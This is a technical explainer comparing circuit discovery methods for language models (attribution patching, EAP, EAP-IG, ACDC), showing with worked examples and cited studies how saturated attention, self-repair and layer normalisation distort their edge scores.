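# Shared approximation errors in attribution patching, integrated gradients and ACDC

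## How circuit discovery methods score a model's connections

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of this research studies circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for one of the network's behaviours. One such behaviour in language models is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". Researchers found the first circuits by hand, intervening on one component after another. Since 2023, they have also had automatic methods that take a model and a set of prompts and return a circuit.

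When two of these methods return nearly the same circuit for a behaviour that nobody has analysed by hand, how strongly their agreement supports the circuit depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, the methods will seldom make the same mistake, so a connection that both select probably matters. But methods that rely on the same approximation can miss the same connection for the same reason, and this shared error makes their circuits more similar.

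Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested their method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* by comparing its output with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Here there is no such reference, so only the two circuits can be compared with each other, and structure alone can mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held a simple copying task fixed, varied only how common the tokens in the prompts were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed visibly by token frequency, yet each worked broadly on the others' prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. So different structures were poor evidence of different mechanisms. Whether similar structure is better evidence of a shared mechanism depends on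 what each method computes for a single connection.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token of the prompt, called the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth equals the initial token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes out this sum.

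The components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply a non-linear transformation at each position separately. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. A softmax function turns these matches into weights that sum to one. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before it enters a component.

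Because the residual stream is a sum, one can represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the token embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the final output. Each node has an edge to every later node, and adding up what the earlier nodes u send along their edges to a node v gives the input of v. A circuit then consists of some of these edges and the nodes they connect.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the model on which researchers have tried most of these methods. The number follows from the architecture, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head in the last layer receives input from the embedding and from the 132 heads and 11 MLPs in earlier layers, for a total of 144 sources. Each source counts as three edges because the head's query, key and value are separate inputs. Across the whole model, 31,320 edges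 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

### Patching one edge

To find out whether an edge matters, researchers intervene on it. They need a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a closely matched corrupted prompt, which doesn't. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, so that nothing in the sentence still favours Mary over John. They also need a metric, a number that measures the behaviour. For IOI, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score the model gives a candidate next token. GPT-2 small averages 3.80 on this metric with clean prompts and 0.03 with corrupted ones.

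Activation patching replaces a node's output in a clean run with the same node's output on the corrupted prompt, then lets the rest of the model compute as usual. Let zᵤ be the output of node u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. To patch only the edge from u to v, one replaces zᵤ with z′ᵤ only in the sum that enters v. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this path patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and explain why the extra precision is useful. Patching a whole head can show that it influences the output, but not whether the influence is direct or passes through a second head. Patching the edges separately shows which path the influence takes.

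The patching effect of the edge is the change in the metric that results. Formulas in this literature mostly use a loss L, which for present purposes is the metric with its sign reversed, so that L rises when the behaviour weakens:

Δ = L(clean run with the edge set to z′ᵤ) − L(clean run)

The gradient methods below approximate this quantity. Measuring it directly takes one run of the model per edge, so measuring every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs for each batch of prompts. Larger models have more edges, and each run is slower.

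### Replacing the intervention with a gradient

In 2023 Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described a shortcut that grew out of a project at the AI company Anthropic. The idea is to treat the patch as a small step and the model as a straight line over the length of that step. Let δ = z′ᵤ − zᵤ be the change that the patch makes. A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

L(zᵤ + δ) = L(zᵤ) + δ · ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ + …

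Here ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to what the edge carries, taken at its clean value, and H is the matrix of second derivatives at the same point. Subtract L(zᵤ) from both sides and the left-hand side becomes the patching effect Δ. Attribution patching keeps the first term on the right and drops the others:

Δ ≈ δ · ∇L

The linearisation error is everything the linear approximation drops. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split it into the quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ and a remainder that, for a smooth enough metric, grows at most with the cube of the size of δ. The approximation is therefore good when the step δ is short or the model is nearly linear along it, but you can't tell from the formula itself whether either is true. Three years after Nanda's write-up, Zhang and Wang still describe attribution patching as a standard tool for deciding which components matter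 in large models.

The reason for its popularity is cost. Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, scoring every head at every position this way is about 30,000 times faster than patching each in turn. The same write-up extended the formula to pairs of components. Syed and colleagues turned that extension into a method for finding circuits and named it edge attribution patching, EAP. Its score for the edge from u to v is

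(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v. That the formula can use a gradient belonging to v, with no separate gradient for each edge, is a consequence of addition. The input of v is a plain sum, so a small nudge to L arriving through one edge has exactly the effect of the same nudge arriving through any other.

Three passes through the model therefore supply all the values needed to compute the scores. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the z′ᵤ, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives all the zᵤ, and a backward pass from the clean output, the standard way to compute gradients, gives ∇ᵥL for every v at once. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send output and 445 inputs that receive it (three for each of the 144 heads, one for each MLP and one for the final output). One matrix multiplication combines the 157 differences with the 445 gradients,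 and the products include the scores of all 32,491 edges. Syed and colleagues average each score over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits were more faithful when built by a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. The same scores can therefore produce different circuits, depending on how the edges are selected.

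The EAP score multiplies the difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ, which is exact, by the gradient ∇ᵥL, which is the only source of approximation. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of how the output of v responds to a small change in its input and how L responds to a small change in the output of v. EAP therefore approximates v as linear, including its softmax or other non-linearity and the layer normalisation in front of it, and does the same for everything that comes after v. If either response is flat at the clean input, as that of v is when its attention is saturated, the score is close to zero however much z′ᵤ and zᵤ differ. The 144 edges into the query of a last-layer head all use the same gradient, so a poor approximation there distorts all their scores.

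### EAP-IG and ACDC

Hanna and colleagues proposed a remedy for flat spots: take the gradient at several points between the two prompts and average. They borrowed the idea from integrated gradients (IG), an older technique for scoring the importance of input features, and called the result EAP-IG. A prompt is a string of words and cannot be half one thing and half another, but its token embeddings are vectors and can. With z for the embeddings of the clean prompt and z′ for those of the corrupted one, the score is

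(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, the value they chose, the model runs on inputs that are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent clean. With m = 1, it runs only on the clean input, and the formula reduces to EAP. For larger m, the formula keeps EAP's activation difference and changes only the gradient. Blending the prompts shifts every activation in the model together, so the average estimates something other than the effect of patching one edge alone. Even so, Makou and colleagues (2026) cite the method as having the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

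Averaging also allows a wider choice of metrics. A convenient general-purpose metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's distribution over next tokens has moved from the original model's. On the unpatched clean run, the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient and every EAP score are also zero. Syed and colleagues avoided it for that reason. EAP-IG can use it because the gradient is generally not zero on blended inputs.

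ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tests each edge by intervening on it, without using gradients. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC starts with the full graph and visits the nodes from the output back towards the input. At each node, it sets one incoming edge at a time to its corrupted value, runs the model and measures how much the KL divergence from the original model has grown. If the growth is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently, leaving it at its corrupted value in all later tests; otherwise it restores the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. Each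 test is a real intervention, but it runs on a model already altered by previous removals, so the result can depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

### Noising and denoising

The patches so far have all inserted corrupted values into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. An edge scores highly under noising if the behaviour breaks without its clean value, meaning the value is necessary. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted prompt, inserting a clean value and checking whether the behaviour returns. A high score then means the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

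Noising and denoising can find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small hypothetical circuit. Suppose component C is active only if both A and B are. Noising either A or B switches C off, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose C is active if either A or B is. Denoising finds both, but noising only one has no effect, because the other keeps C active. Language models contain redundant components of this second kind, such as backup heads that take over when the usual head fails.

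A gradient score also has a direction, which depends on the run used to compute the gradient. Nanda's write-up concentrated on denoising and computed the gradient on the corrupted run. EAP, as Syed and colleagues defined it, computes the gradient on the clean run and so approximates noising, which is also the direction of ACDC's interventions. Before comparing two circuits, it is worth checking that both come from the same direction. Otherwise, they may disagree only because one method tested for necessary edges and the other for sufficient ones.

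### One edge in numbers

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. The residual stream has two dimensions. Node u adds (2.0, 0.5) to it on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, so the difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ is (−1.5, 1.0). Node v computes a number s, which is 0.4 times the first coordinate of its input minus 0.2 times the second, and outputs tanh(s), an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. On the clean prompt, u contributes 0.7 to s and the other nodes contribute 0.3, so s = 1.0. Of the nodes that feed into v, only u changes between the two prompts. The metric is three times v's output, and L is the negative of the metric.

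Real patching changes s by 0.4 × (−1.5) − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2. The output of v falls from 0.762 to 0.197, and the metric falls from 2.28 to 0.59. The patching effect, measured as the rise in L, is 1.69.

EAP needs the gradient at the clean input. The slope of tanh at 1.0 is 0.420, so L changes by −3 × 0.420 = −1.26 per unit of s. Multiplying by the weights 0.4 and −0.2 gives ∇ᵥL = (−0.504, 0.252), and the score is

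(−1.5) × (−0.504) + 1.0 × 0.252 = 1.01

The linearisation error is 0.68, or two fifths of the true effect. It arises because the curve is flatter at s = 1.0 than over most of the range between s = 0.2 and s = 1.0.

A gradient from the corrupted run errs in the opposite direction, overestimating the size of the effect. At s = 0.2 the slope is 0.961, so the estimate is 3 × 0.961 × 0.8 = 2.31, well above the actual 1.69. EAP-IG gives a score between the two gradient estimates. If the output of u changes linearly with the blend, the five inputs put s at 0.36, 0.52, 0.68, 0.84 and 1.0, the average slope is 0.650, and the score is 1.56.

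With a cut-off at 1.2, real patching and EAP-IG would both keep this edge and EAP would discard it. An edge that matters but scores too low is a false negative, which Nanda considered the more serious kind of error for a method meant to produce a shortlist. A researcher who then patches the shortlisted edges will find any that scored too high, but won't test the edges left off the list.

The passes in the table are for one batch of prompt pairs.

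| Method | What it computes | Where the gradient is taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of every edge | The patching effect of each edge, with the rest of the model intact | No gradient | One forward pass per edge (32,491 in GPT-2 small), plus one clean and one corrupted run |
| Attribution patching in Nanda's denoising form | First-order estimate of the effect of inserting a clean value into the corrupted run | Corrupted run | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
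| EAP | First-order estimate of the patching effect of each edge | Clean run, at the input of the receiving node | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG | The same activation difference times an averaged gradient | m blends of the two prompts, the last of them fully clean | m + 1 forward and m backward passes, usually with m = 5 |
| ACDC | The change in output when an edge goes, given all earlier removals | No gradient | One forward pass per edge tested, one after another, plus one clean and one corrupted run |

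## Errors from saturated attention

In the tanh example, EAP lost two fifths of an edge's effect. Inside an attention head it can lose more than 99 per cent, because the softmax becomes almost flat once the head puts nearly all its attention on one position. This affects only edges into a head's query or key. Edges into a value bypass the softmax, and the head's output is linear in its values when the attention weights are fixed. But queries and keys receive 20,880 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, or 64 per cent, so most EAP scores can have this error.

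### One key and its sigmoid

For one query, call its scaled match with the key at position t the attention logit ℓₜ, which is a different quantity from the next-token logits in the metric. With j running over the query's own position and all earlier ones, the softmax gives position t the weight

aₜ = exp(ℓₜ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If a patch changes only the key at t, the other logits keep their values. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(ℓₜ) then gives

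aₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), with r = ℓₜ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), where the sum now leaves out t

The attention weight aₜ is the sigmoid of r, the logit of t relative to all the others combined. Its slope, aₜ(1 − aₜ), peaks at 0.25 when t has half the head's attention, and falls towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose that r = 8 on the clean prompt. The head gives t 0.9997 of its attention, and the slope is 0.000335. Patching one edge into the key lowers the logit by 10, which takes r to −2 and the attention weight to 0.119, a loss of 0.880. The gradient estimate of this loss is 10 × 0.000335 = 0.0034, about 260 times too small. If the metric falls by 2 for each unit of attention that t loses, and everything after the softmax is linear, the patching effect is 1.76 and the EAP score is 0.0067.

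On the corrupted run, where r = −2, the slope is 0.105 and the gradient predicts a change of 1.05, which is slightly too large and impossible for a weight that cannot exceed one. For the same edge and the same two prompts, approximating noising therefore produces a false negative, while approximating denoising produces a mild overestimate. Other values of r show that which approximation goes wrong depends on which prompt saturates the head.

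| Relative logit, clean to corrupted | Real loss of attention | Loss predicted from the clean run | Loss predicted from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | 0.880 | 0.0034 | 1.05 |
| 2 to −8 | 0.880 | 1.05 | 0.0034 |
| 8 to −8 | 0.999 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| 1 to −1 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.393 |

When the logits are moderate, as in the last row, the gradient is only 15 per cent too low. When the two prompts saturate the head in opposite directions, reversing the patching doesn't help, because the curve is flat at both ends.

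This flatness at both ends can occur in real models. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) followed the gradient for one edge on the IOI task as the input moved between the two prompts. At the clean end, where EAP takes its only gradient, the gradient was close to zero. EAP-IG's straight path did better, but the gradient was still close to zero over its first and last fifths. One edge doesn't show how common this is, and they didn't trace the flatness to a softmax specifically. For the edge that takes r from 8 to −2, a five-step average gives 0.75 if the logit changes evenly along the path.

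Patching a query changes all of its attention logits at once, so the weights no longer follow a single sigmoid, but the gradient still fails in the same way. The derivative of one weight with respect to another position's logit is minus the product of the two weights. When any weight is close to 1, all of these products are close to zero.

### Recomputing the softmax

Exact attention weights are cheap to compute, since they need only queries and keys that the model has already produced. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used this to repair attribution patching for queries and keys. They compute the effect of a patch on the attention weights exactly and use a gradient only from the weights onward. For queries, the procedure is:

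1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every query.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of L with respect to each weight.
3. Match each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights that real patching of that query would produce.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient for that weight and add up the products.

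As a formula, with k running over the positions to which the query can attend:

score of a query = Σₖ (aₖ patched − aₖ clean) · ∂L/∂aₖ

In the example, the weight on t changes by −0.880 and its gradient is −2, so the repaired score is 1.76 if the other positions contribute nothing to the metric. This equals the true effect because everything after the softmax is linear in the example. In a real model, the later layers are also nonlinear, so the repaired score still contains the error from approximating them as linear.

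Keys need more computation because every later query can attend to the same key. The repaired score of a key therefore sums the formula over all those queries. A naive implementation recomputes a full row of attention weights for each pair of query and key, so the computation per head grows with the cube of the prompt length T.

The shortcut is the sigmoid again. Patching the key at t changes only one logit in each row. The other weights in that row grow or shrink together, keeping their proportions to one another, so the new weight on t determines the whole row. To find it, one takes the log-odds of the old weight, log(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)), adds the change in the logit and applies the sigmoid. Writing gₖ for ∂L/∂aₖ and Δaₜ for the change in the weight on t, the contribution from one query is

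Δaₜ / (1 − aₜ) · (gₜ − Σₖ aₖgₖ)

The computation now grows only with the square of T. In a saturated head, 1 − aₜ is tiny and the fraction becomes very large in magnitude (about −2,600 in the example), so the published algorithm uses logarithms to avoid numerical overflow. For all queries and keys together, the repair takes less compute than two forward passes.

The repair takes more computation for edges, because each source of an edge into a query or key needs its own softmax calculation. Kramár and colleagues derived the extra computation for these edges as a multiple of the multiplications that combine activation differences with gradients. The multiple is the smaller of (T + 1)/2 and dₖ(1 + (T + 1)/(2d)), where T is the number of tokens in the prompt, dₖ is the size of a key and d is the size of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, where dₖ = 64 and d = 768, it is 8 for a prompt of 15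 tokens and about 106 for one of 1,000. The number of passes through the model doesn't grow like this, so for short prompts the repair still takes far less computation than patching each edge.

### Evidence from Pythia-12B

To see whether saturation matters in practice, Kramár and colleagues patched every attention node in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and compared the true effects with the estimates. They treated the query, key, value and output of each head at each token position as separate nodes. The clean prompt paired Barcelona with Spain, which the corrupted prompt replaced with Beijing and China.

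They then plotted each node's rank by true effect against its rank by estimated effect. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important nodes very low. Colouring the points by how much the patch changed attention showed that many of these false negatives were queries and keys whose attention weights had shifted substantially. Saturation should produce this pattern of large changes in attention with small gradients. Recomputing the softmax removed many of the false negatives. On this prompt pair, it accounted for most of the improvement from their full method, AtP*, which also corrects for cancelling paths.

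The plots cover a single prompt pair, but the wider experiments used models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and included a set of 120 IOI prompt pairs. For attention nodes on such sets, the paper recommends attribution patching with the softmax repair. Its evidence concerns how nodes rank, so it doesn't show how close the repaired scores are in size to the true effects. Nor does the paper measure how often unimportant nodes scored too high. It derives the edge version that EAP would need and estimates the compute required, but tests only nodes.

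On IOI, the full method ranked nodes notably worse when the true effects came from denoising, and this remains unexplained. The sigmoid is unlikely to be the reason, because the repair computes the softmax exactly in either direction.

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue more broadly that local repairs like this one miss most of the error because it arises further downstream. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response differed from the curvature at the patched component by a factor of between 2 and 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. However, they measured this for MLP neurons and left AtP* out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity. Their result therefore suggests that some error remains after the softmax repair, but it doesn't establish how much remains for queries and keys. Their own second-order correction also works poorly when the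 softmax is saturated, raising the estimate in the example only from 0.0034 to 0.020.

### When several positions carry the same information

The softmax can also hide the effect of an attention logit when no single weight is close to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that attends to several positions with similar values. Lowering the logit of one position shifts weight to the others, which supply the same information, so the head's output hardly changes. The paper calls this attention self-repair.

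The simplest example has three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions leaves all the attention on the other, so the output is still 1. Removing both sends the attention to the third position, so the output drops to 0.

The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let z be the output that the analysis tracks and gₖ its gradient with respect to the weight on position k. Raising the logit of position j increases the weight on j and takes weight from every other position in proportion to what it has. The net effect is

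∂z/∂ℓⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ aₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the other positions have the same gradient g, the expression becomes aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)(gⱼ − g), where aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) is the slope of the sigmoid. Saturation makes this slope small. Self-repair makes gⱼ − gₖ small for the positions that hold most of the attention, which can happen even at aⱼ = 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest.

A small change to the example shows why the two problems call for different remedies. Let the weights be 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, with the same values, so that the output is 0.98. Lowering the first logit by 10 reduces the output by only 0.019, but the gradient predicts 0.098, so it overestimates the effect of this patch. Lowering the first two logits by 10 each reduces the output by 0.978. Recomputing the softmax would correct the single-patch estimate from 0.098 to 0.019. That is the right answer for a single patch, but it makes the key look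 even less important. Self-repair is thus mostly a limit of testing one thing at a time, and it affects real patching too.

This is the redundant case that Heimersheim and Nanda described for whole components, but it occurs inside one softmax. Actual denoising detects the redundancy, because when both logits start out low, restoring either one brings the output back to 0.96. A gradient from the corrupted run misses it, because both weights are close to zero there and the predicted gain is only 0.011.

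Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on tasks such as fact checking and sentiment classification. They took attention rows containing at least one of the most important 1 per cent of weights, and kept those with two or more weights above 0.01. They counted a row as a case of self-repair if the gradients gₖ at those positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. Every input contained such rows, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

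These counts depend on long prompts and on thresholds that the researchers chose to obtain a countable set of cases. Average input length ranged from 78 to 1,184 tokens, while an IOI sentence has about 15. A model with 144 heads has 43,200 attention rows for a prompt of 300 tokens, so even 1,200 cases could be a small share of the total. Interventions provide better evidence. In the rows the researchers had identified, removing the two largest attention logits together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They built a modified backward pass, GIM, to approximate that joint effect.

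### Leaving the softmax out

One way to deal with unreliable gradients through the softmax is not to use them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) tested this approach for measuring the importance of input tokens. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output score and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until every token has a share. The reference was leave-one-out, which masks one token, runs the model again and records the change in the output. This measures a token's effect by intervening on it, as activation patching does for a component.

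You et al. compared two forms of LRP. AttnLRP sends relevance back through both the values and the attention weights. It linearizes the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion, so it relies on much the same approximation as EAP. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. On a BERT model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, skipping the softmax raised the average correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on the short texts of the SST dataset, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset. They suggest that tokens in longer texts carry more correlated information.

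They also treated the attention weights as constants in only some layers. Correlation rose most when they skipped the softmax in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12 on SST. This supports the view that the softmax step makes attributions worse, but it doesn't isolate saturation as the cause, because treating the weights as constants also removes the rule that AttnLRP uses to divide relevance between weights and values. Their account of the softmax error also includes a case without saturated weights, in which the logits are large but similar, attention is spread evenly, and a first-order expansion misses the large effect of removing one input.

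Skipping the softmax is a serious drawback for circuit discovery. CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance, so a circuit method built on it would assign zero to all 20,880 edges into queries and keys in GPT-2 small, including those that determine where each head attends. Two methods that both skipped the softmax would agree on all these edges, whether or not the edges mattered.

### Signs to look for, and which methods share the error

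Saturation is easy to detect from activations that EAP already computes. The main sign is an attention weight near 1 on the clean prompt that changes substantially when a corrupted query or key replaces the clean one. At a weight of 0.99, the slope of the sigmoid is only 4 per cent of its maximum. The same check applies to weights near 0, because a patch can also move attention towards a position that receives little on the clean prompt. Recomputing the softmax gives the real change, and if this differs greatly from the gradient's prediction, the edges into that query or key are suspect.

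A circuit may be missing edges because of saturated attention if it contains a head's output and edges into its value, but none into its query or key. Such a circuit includes what the head copies but not how it chooses where to copy from. This omission may be correct. Kramár and colleagues point out that a query can have a negligible effect if it is the same on both prompts, in which case its activation difference and true effect are both zero. If the query or key does differ between the prompts and attention changes with it, the missing edges are probably false negatives.

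Self-repair needs a different check because the attention weights may look normal. One can apply the test used by Edin and colleagues by finding two or more positions with noticeable weight and nearly equal gradients gₖ, then patching their keys together. If the joint effect is well above the sum of the separate effects, the single-edge scores are too low.

EAP and node-level attribution patching have the full saturation error when they take gradients at a saturated prompt. EAP-IG has a smaller error, but in the same direction, on edges whose path is flat at both ends, so saturation may explain why an edge into a query or key is missing from both the EAP and EAP-IG circuits. Activation patching and ACDC avoid this error because they recompute the softmax in every test. If either also shows no effect, saturation is no longer a likely explanation, but self-repair still is, because other positions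 can compensate for a single patch. ACDC is partly protected from self-repair because its removals accumulate. In the example with weights of 0.49, removing the first key has an effect of 0.019, so ACDC could drop it, but removing the second would then have an effect of 0.96. ACDC would therefore keep one of two equally important keys, and the order of the tests would determine which.

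## Errors from layer normalisation

Every edge passes through layer normalisation, even edges into an attention head's value input, which bypass the softmax. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before every head and MLP, and again before computing the next-token logits.

### What the gradient ignores

GPT-2 uses a version called LayerNorm, which computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. RMSNorm, common in newer models, leaves out μ. A gradient captures the subtraction, γ and β exactly, so all the error comes from dividing by σ. Apart from a constant factor, this step divides the stream vector n (after centring, for LayerNorm) by its length |n|, which keeps the direction of n but discards its length.

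Doubling n therefore leaves the output unchanged, and the slope in the direction of n is zero. For a change δ in the stream, the gradient predicts an output change of

(δ − n̂(n̂ · δ)) / |n|

where n̂ is n scaled to length one. The formula removes whatever part of δ lies along n and divides the rest by |n|.

Nanda called layer normalisation a particularly thorny non-linearity and worked out when it should cause errors. If δ is at right angles to the residual stream, the gradient treats normalisation as a fixed linear rescaling, which is nearly right for a small patch, but if δ is parallel to the stream, the gradient predicts no effect. Unrelated vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, so the approximation should usually be accurate for the output of a single head.

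When a patch replaces most of the stream, the corrupted stream n′ may be about as long as n but point elsewhere. The change δ = n′ − n then contains −n, which is parallel to n and so contributes nothing to the gradient's estimate. The estimate includes the effect of adding the corrupted content but not of removing the clean content. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost exact for patches of the whole stream near the last layer, because the remaining steps are nearly linear, but found that layer normalisation made them inaccurate. The suggested remedy was to freeze the denominator by treating |n| as a constant in the backward pass.

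### When freezing the denominator helps

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues analyse this remedy with a toy model that computes only n/|n|. Let the clean vector be (1, 0) and the corrupted one (x, y), with length r = √(x² + y²). The real output after the patch is (x/r, y/r). The ordinary gradient predicts (1, y), and the gradient with a frozen denominator predicts (x, y). The distances from the real output are

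ordinary gradient: √(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/r)

frozen denominator: |r − 1|

If the corrupted vector is (0, 1), a quarter turn with no change in length, the real output is also (0, 1). The ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1), an error of 1, while freezing predicts the output exactly. If the corrupted vector is (0.9, 0.1), a small turn that also shortens the vector, the real output is (0.994, 0.110). The ordinary gradient predicts (1, 0.1), an error of about 0.012, while freezing predicts (0.9, 0.1), an error of about 0.094.

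| Corrupted vector | Effect of the patch on the stream | Error of the ordinary gradient | Error with a frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Quarter turn, same length | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.866) | Turn of 60 degrees, same length | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | Small turn, 9 per cent shorter | 0.012 | 0.094 |
| (1, 0.1) | Small addition at right angles | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (0.5, 0) | No turn, half the length | 0 | 0.5 |

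The ordinary gradient is exact for pure changes of length, and freezing is exact for pure turns. Writing c for the cosine of the angle between the two vectors makes the trade-off explicit. The squared error of the ordinary gradient becomes (1 − c)² + (1 − c²)(r − 1)², so for positive c freezing is worse whenever

|r − 1| > (1 − c)/c

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold at a cosine of ½, or 60 degrees. For larger angles, freezing is better unless the corrupted vector is at least twice as long as the clean one. For small angles, freezing is usually worse, because even a slight change in length is enough to make it so. At (0.9, 0.1), where the cosine c is 0.994, a change of 0.6 per cent is enough. They expected freezing to be unhelpful for almost all the nodes in their experiments, because the patches were small relative to the residual stream, but they didn't test this on a real model.

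How much the error matters for a circuit depends on what the metric measures. In the quarter-turn example, the ordinary gradient is correct for a metric that measures only the second coordinate. If the metric measures only the first coordinate, it falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient predicts no change. This false negative arises when the behaviour depends on the content that dominates the clean stream.

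### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

If layer normalisation were the main obstacle, attribution patching should improve in a model that has none. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from GPT-2. They replaced σ with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. For GPT-2 small this took 300 training steps. The resulting model predicted text slightly worse than a control model fine-tuned for equally long with its normalisation intact (a loss of 3.08 against 3.01).

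They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in the original GPT-2 small, the control and the model without normalisation. The prompts were 480 IOI sentences with varied names, places and objects, each paired with versions that had the names in other orders. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer by denoising, one token position at a time. Nanda's argument implies that normalisation should cause the largest errors at these sites.

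Removing layer normalisation made no clear difference to the errors of attribution patching. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues added up the absolute errors over all positions in the control model and subtracted the same sum for the model without normalisation. The average improvement was −0.026 on a normalised logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They concluded that other non-linearities probably limit attribution patching. This is compatible with Zhang and Wang's assumption that layer normalisation is nearly linear in its usual operating range.

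This is good evidence against normalisation as the main source of error for IOI in GPT-2 small, particularly because the test used the most vulnerable sites. It's weaker evidence that the error is negligible:

- Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2 but ran this comparison only on the smallest, with one task. Prompts that differ only in their names may also turn the stream less than prompts on different subjects would.
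- The model without normalisation is a different network. Its heads and MLPs receive inputs of less regular size, which could make their own non-linearities harder to approximate and hide a gain from the missing normalisation.
- In the original model, errors from normalisation may partly cancel errors from the softmax and the MLPs. Removing one of two opposing errors need not reduce the total.
- The patches replaced whole streams, and the experiment didn't measure errors on single edges.

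### The cost of freezing for a single head

The same researchers also measured how freezing the denominator affects estimates of small contributions. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream, normalised the stream again and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this direct effect with an estimate that kept the old σ. Over 1,000 text sequences, the estimate for the original GPT-2 small was off by 49 per cent of the average size of the effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 66 per cent. The two numbers were necessarily identical in the model without normalisation.

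The discrepancy arises because removing a head changes σ, which rescales everything else in the stream, and the frozen estimate omits this rescaling. The figure may overstate the problem for IOI, because a single token's logit includes contributions that raise or lower many tokens' logits together, and these cancel when the metric is a difference between two logits. The figure is still consistent with the toy model, in which freezing σ is inaccurate when a patch is small and changes the length.

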